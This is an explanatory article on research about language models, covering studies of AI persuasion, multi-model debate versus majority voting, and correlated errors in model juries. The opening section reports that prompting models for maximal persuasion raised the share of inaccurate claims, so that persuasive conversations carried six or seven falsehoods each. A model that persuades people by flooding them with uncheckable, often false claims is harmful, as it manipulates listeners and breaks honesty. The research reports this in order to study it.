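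Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction and 78% with the others. Another method had a model write at least 12 replies and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims 2.2 points less accurate.

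The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Its conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. Inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to between six and seven.

The falsehoods may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and a model that makes more claims may also get more of them wrong. The cause makes little difference to the listener, because few people can check 22 claims during a short chat.

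The two bodies of work are compatible. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so researchers could tell when a change of belief was an improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly studied opinions about policy, where moving 10 points towards an assigned position doesn't make someone more or less accurate. Developers who want persuasion to track the truth would have to measure it on questions with known answers and reward the model for moving people towards those answers, whichever side it first took. On questions without known answers, an opponent or a fact-checker could at least challenge claims during the conversation.

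### Models that discuss an answer among themselves

Developers also let several language models discuss a question in the hope of a better answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with simply letting the models vote. They gave five copies of a small model the same question. In the discussion condition, the copies read each other's answers and answered again for several rounds before a final vote. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions, which ranged from arithmetic to medicine:

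| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the whole difference between voting immediately and voting after two rounds comes from the arithmetic task. Without that task, the averages are 73.2% and 73.4%.

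Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how the copies influence each other. Each copy gives a weight a to the right answer and b to wrong ones, and it answers correctly with probability p = a/(a + b). If it then reads n answers, of which r are right, it adds them to its weights, so that

new p = (a + r)/(a + b + n).

Suppose a is 3 and b is 2 for all five copies, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each copy reads all five answers, including its own. If four are right, p rises to 7/10, and if two are right, it falls to 5/10. On average three are right, which gives 6/10, the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays the same on average a martingale. The theorem holds whenever the copies whose answers a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself.

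Discussion can still make the vote less accurate. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, each copy is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The copies have all read the same answers, so they now tend to be wrong together.

The copies in the theorem only count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so the theorem doesn't prove that arguments are useless. A good explanation of Wason's card puzzle, for example, can convince people who had the wrong answer. Discussion raises expected accuracy only if right answers attract more converts than their numbers alone would. Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that this rarely happened with these models.

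On arithmetic, Qwen's first vote was right 99% of the time, a single copy 81%, and the vote after five rounds of discussion 67%. The theory can't easily explain this drop. Shared errors could cancel the benefit of voting, but they shouldn't leave the group well below a single copy, so discussion itself probably did some harm.

Choi and colleagues also tried locking in each right answer as soon as a copy gave it, which raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%. This requires an answer key. It also exaggerates what good arguments could achieve, because a copy that guesses between two options in each of five rounds will pick the right one at least once 97% of the time. A practical version, in which copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers, improved on ordinary discussion but did no better on average than the first vote.

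Giving the copies different roles helped on one task. When they played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. With a similar mix of roles on school mathematics, voting did much better than discussion.

### Why extra votes add so little

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. Majorities of language models fall short of this figure because the models tend to fail on the same questions. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this tendency in models that had to pick the better of two responses. They ran each model several times and calculated the correlation ρ between the runs' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the runs fail on exactly the same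 items. On one test, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

To predict a jury's accuracy, Yang and colleagues assume that each question has its own chance q of getting a right answer from a juror. If jurors are right with probability p on average, q follows a beta distribution with parameters

ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

When ρ is high, most values of q are close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the jurors are right or nearly all are wrong. With p = 70%, this formula predicts that a majority vote of five jurors will be right 76.5% of the time if ρ is 0.2 and 70.6% of the time if ρ is 0.7. On the same test, its predictions were typically within 1 percentage point of the juries' actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about 8 percentage points.

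The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. Five jurors with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right only about 43% of the time, because each was wrong more often than right. Correlated errors therefore also limit how much voting lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong.

Some shared errors come from the order in which jurors see the two responses. The newest MiniMax model in the study changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. If every juror sees the same order, this bias pushes all the votes the same way, but showing half the jurors the opposite order would partly cancel it. Using different models is a less certain remedy, because Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also fell short of what independence would predict, at least when all the jurors received the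 same prompt.

Pairs of models also debated their verdicts. When the second-smallest Qwen3 model debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's final accuracy was 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 achieved alone. The weaker model may have just adopted its partner's answers. The software also counted unreadable first replies as votes for the first response and did not record how often this happened, so part of the apparent improvement may be unrelated to debate.

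To track the truth, a group of models would need some way for a correct minority to win. Developers could record every model's answer before the discussion, so that the first vote isn't lost, and have the models settle disputes by using a calculator or checking a source instead of voting. They would also have to score the group against known answers, because copies of one model can all agree on the same mistake.
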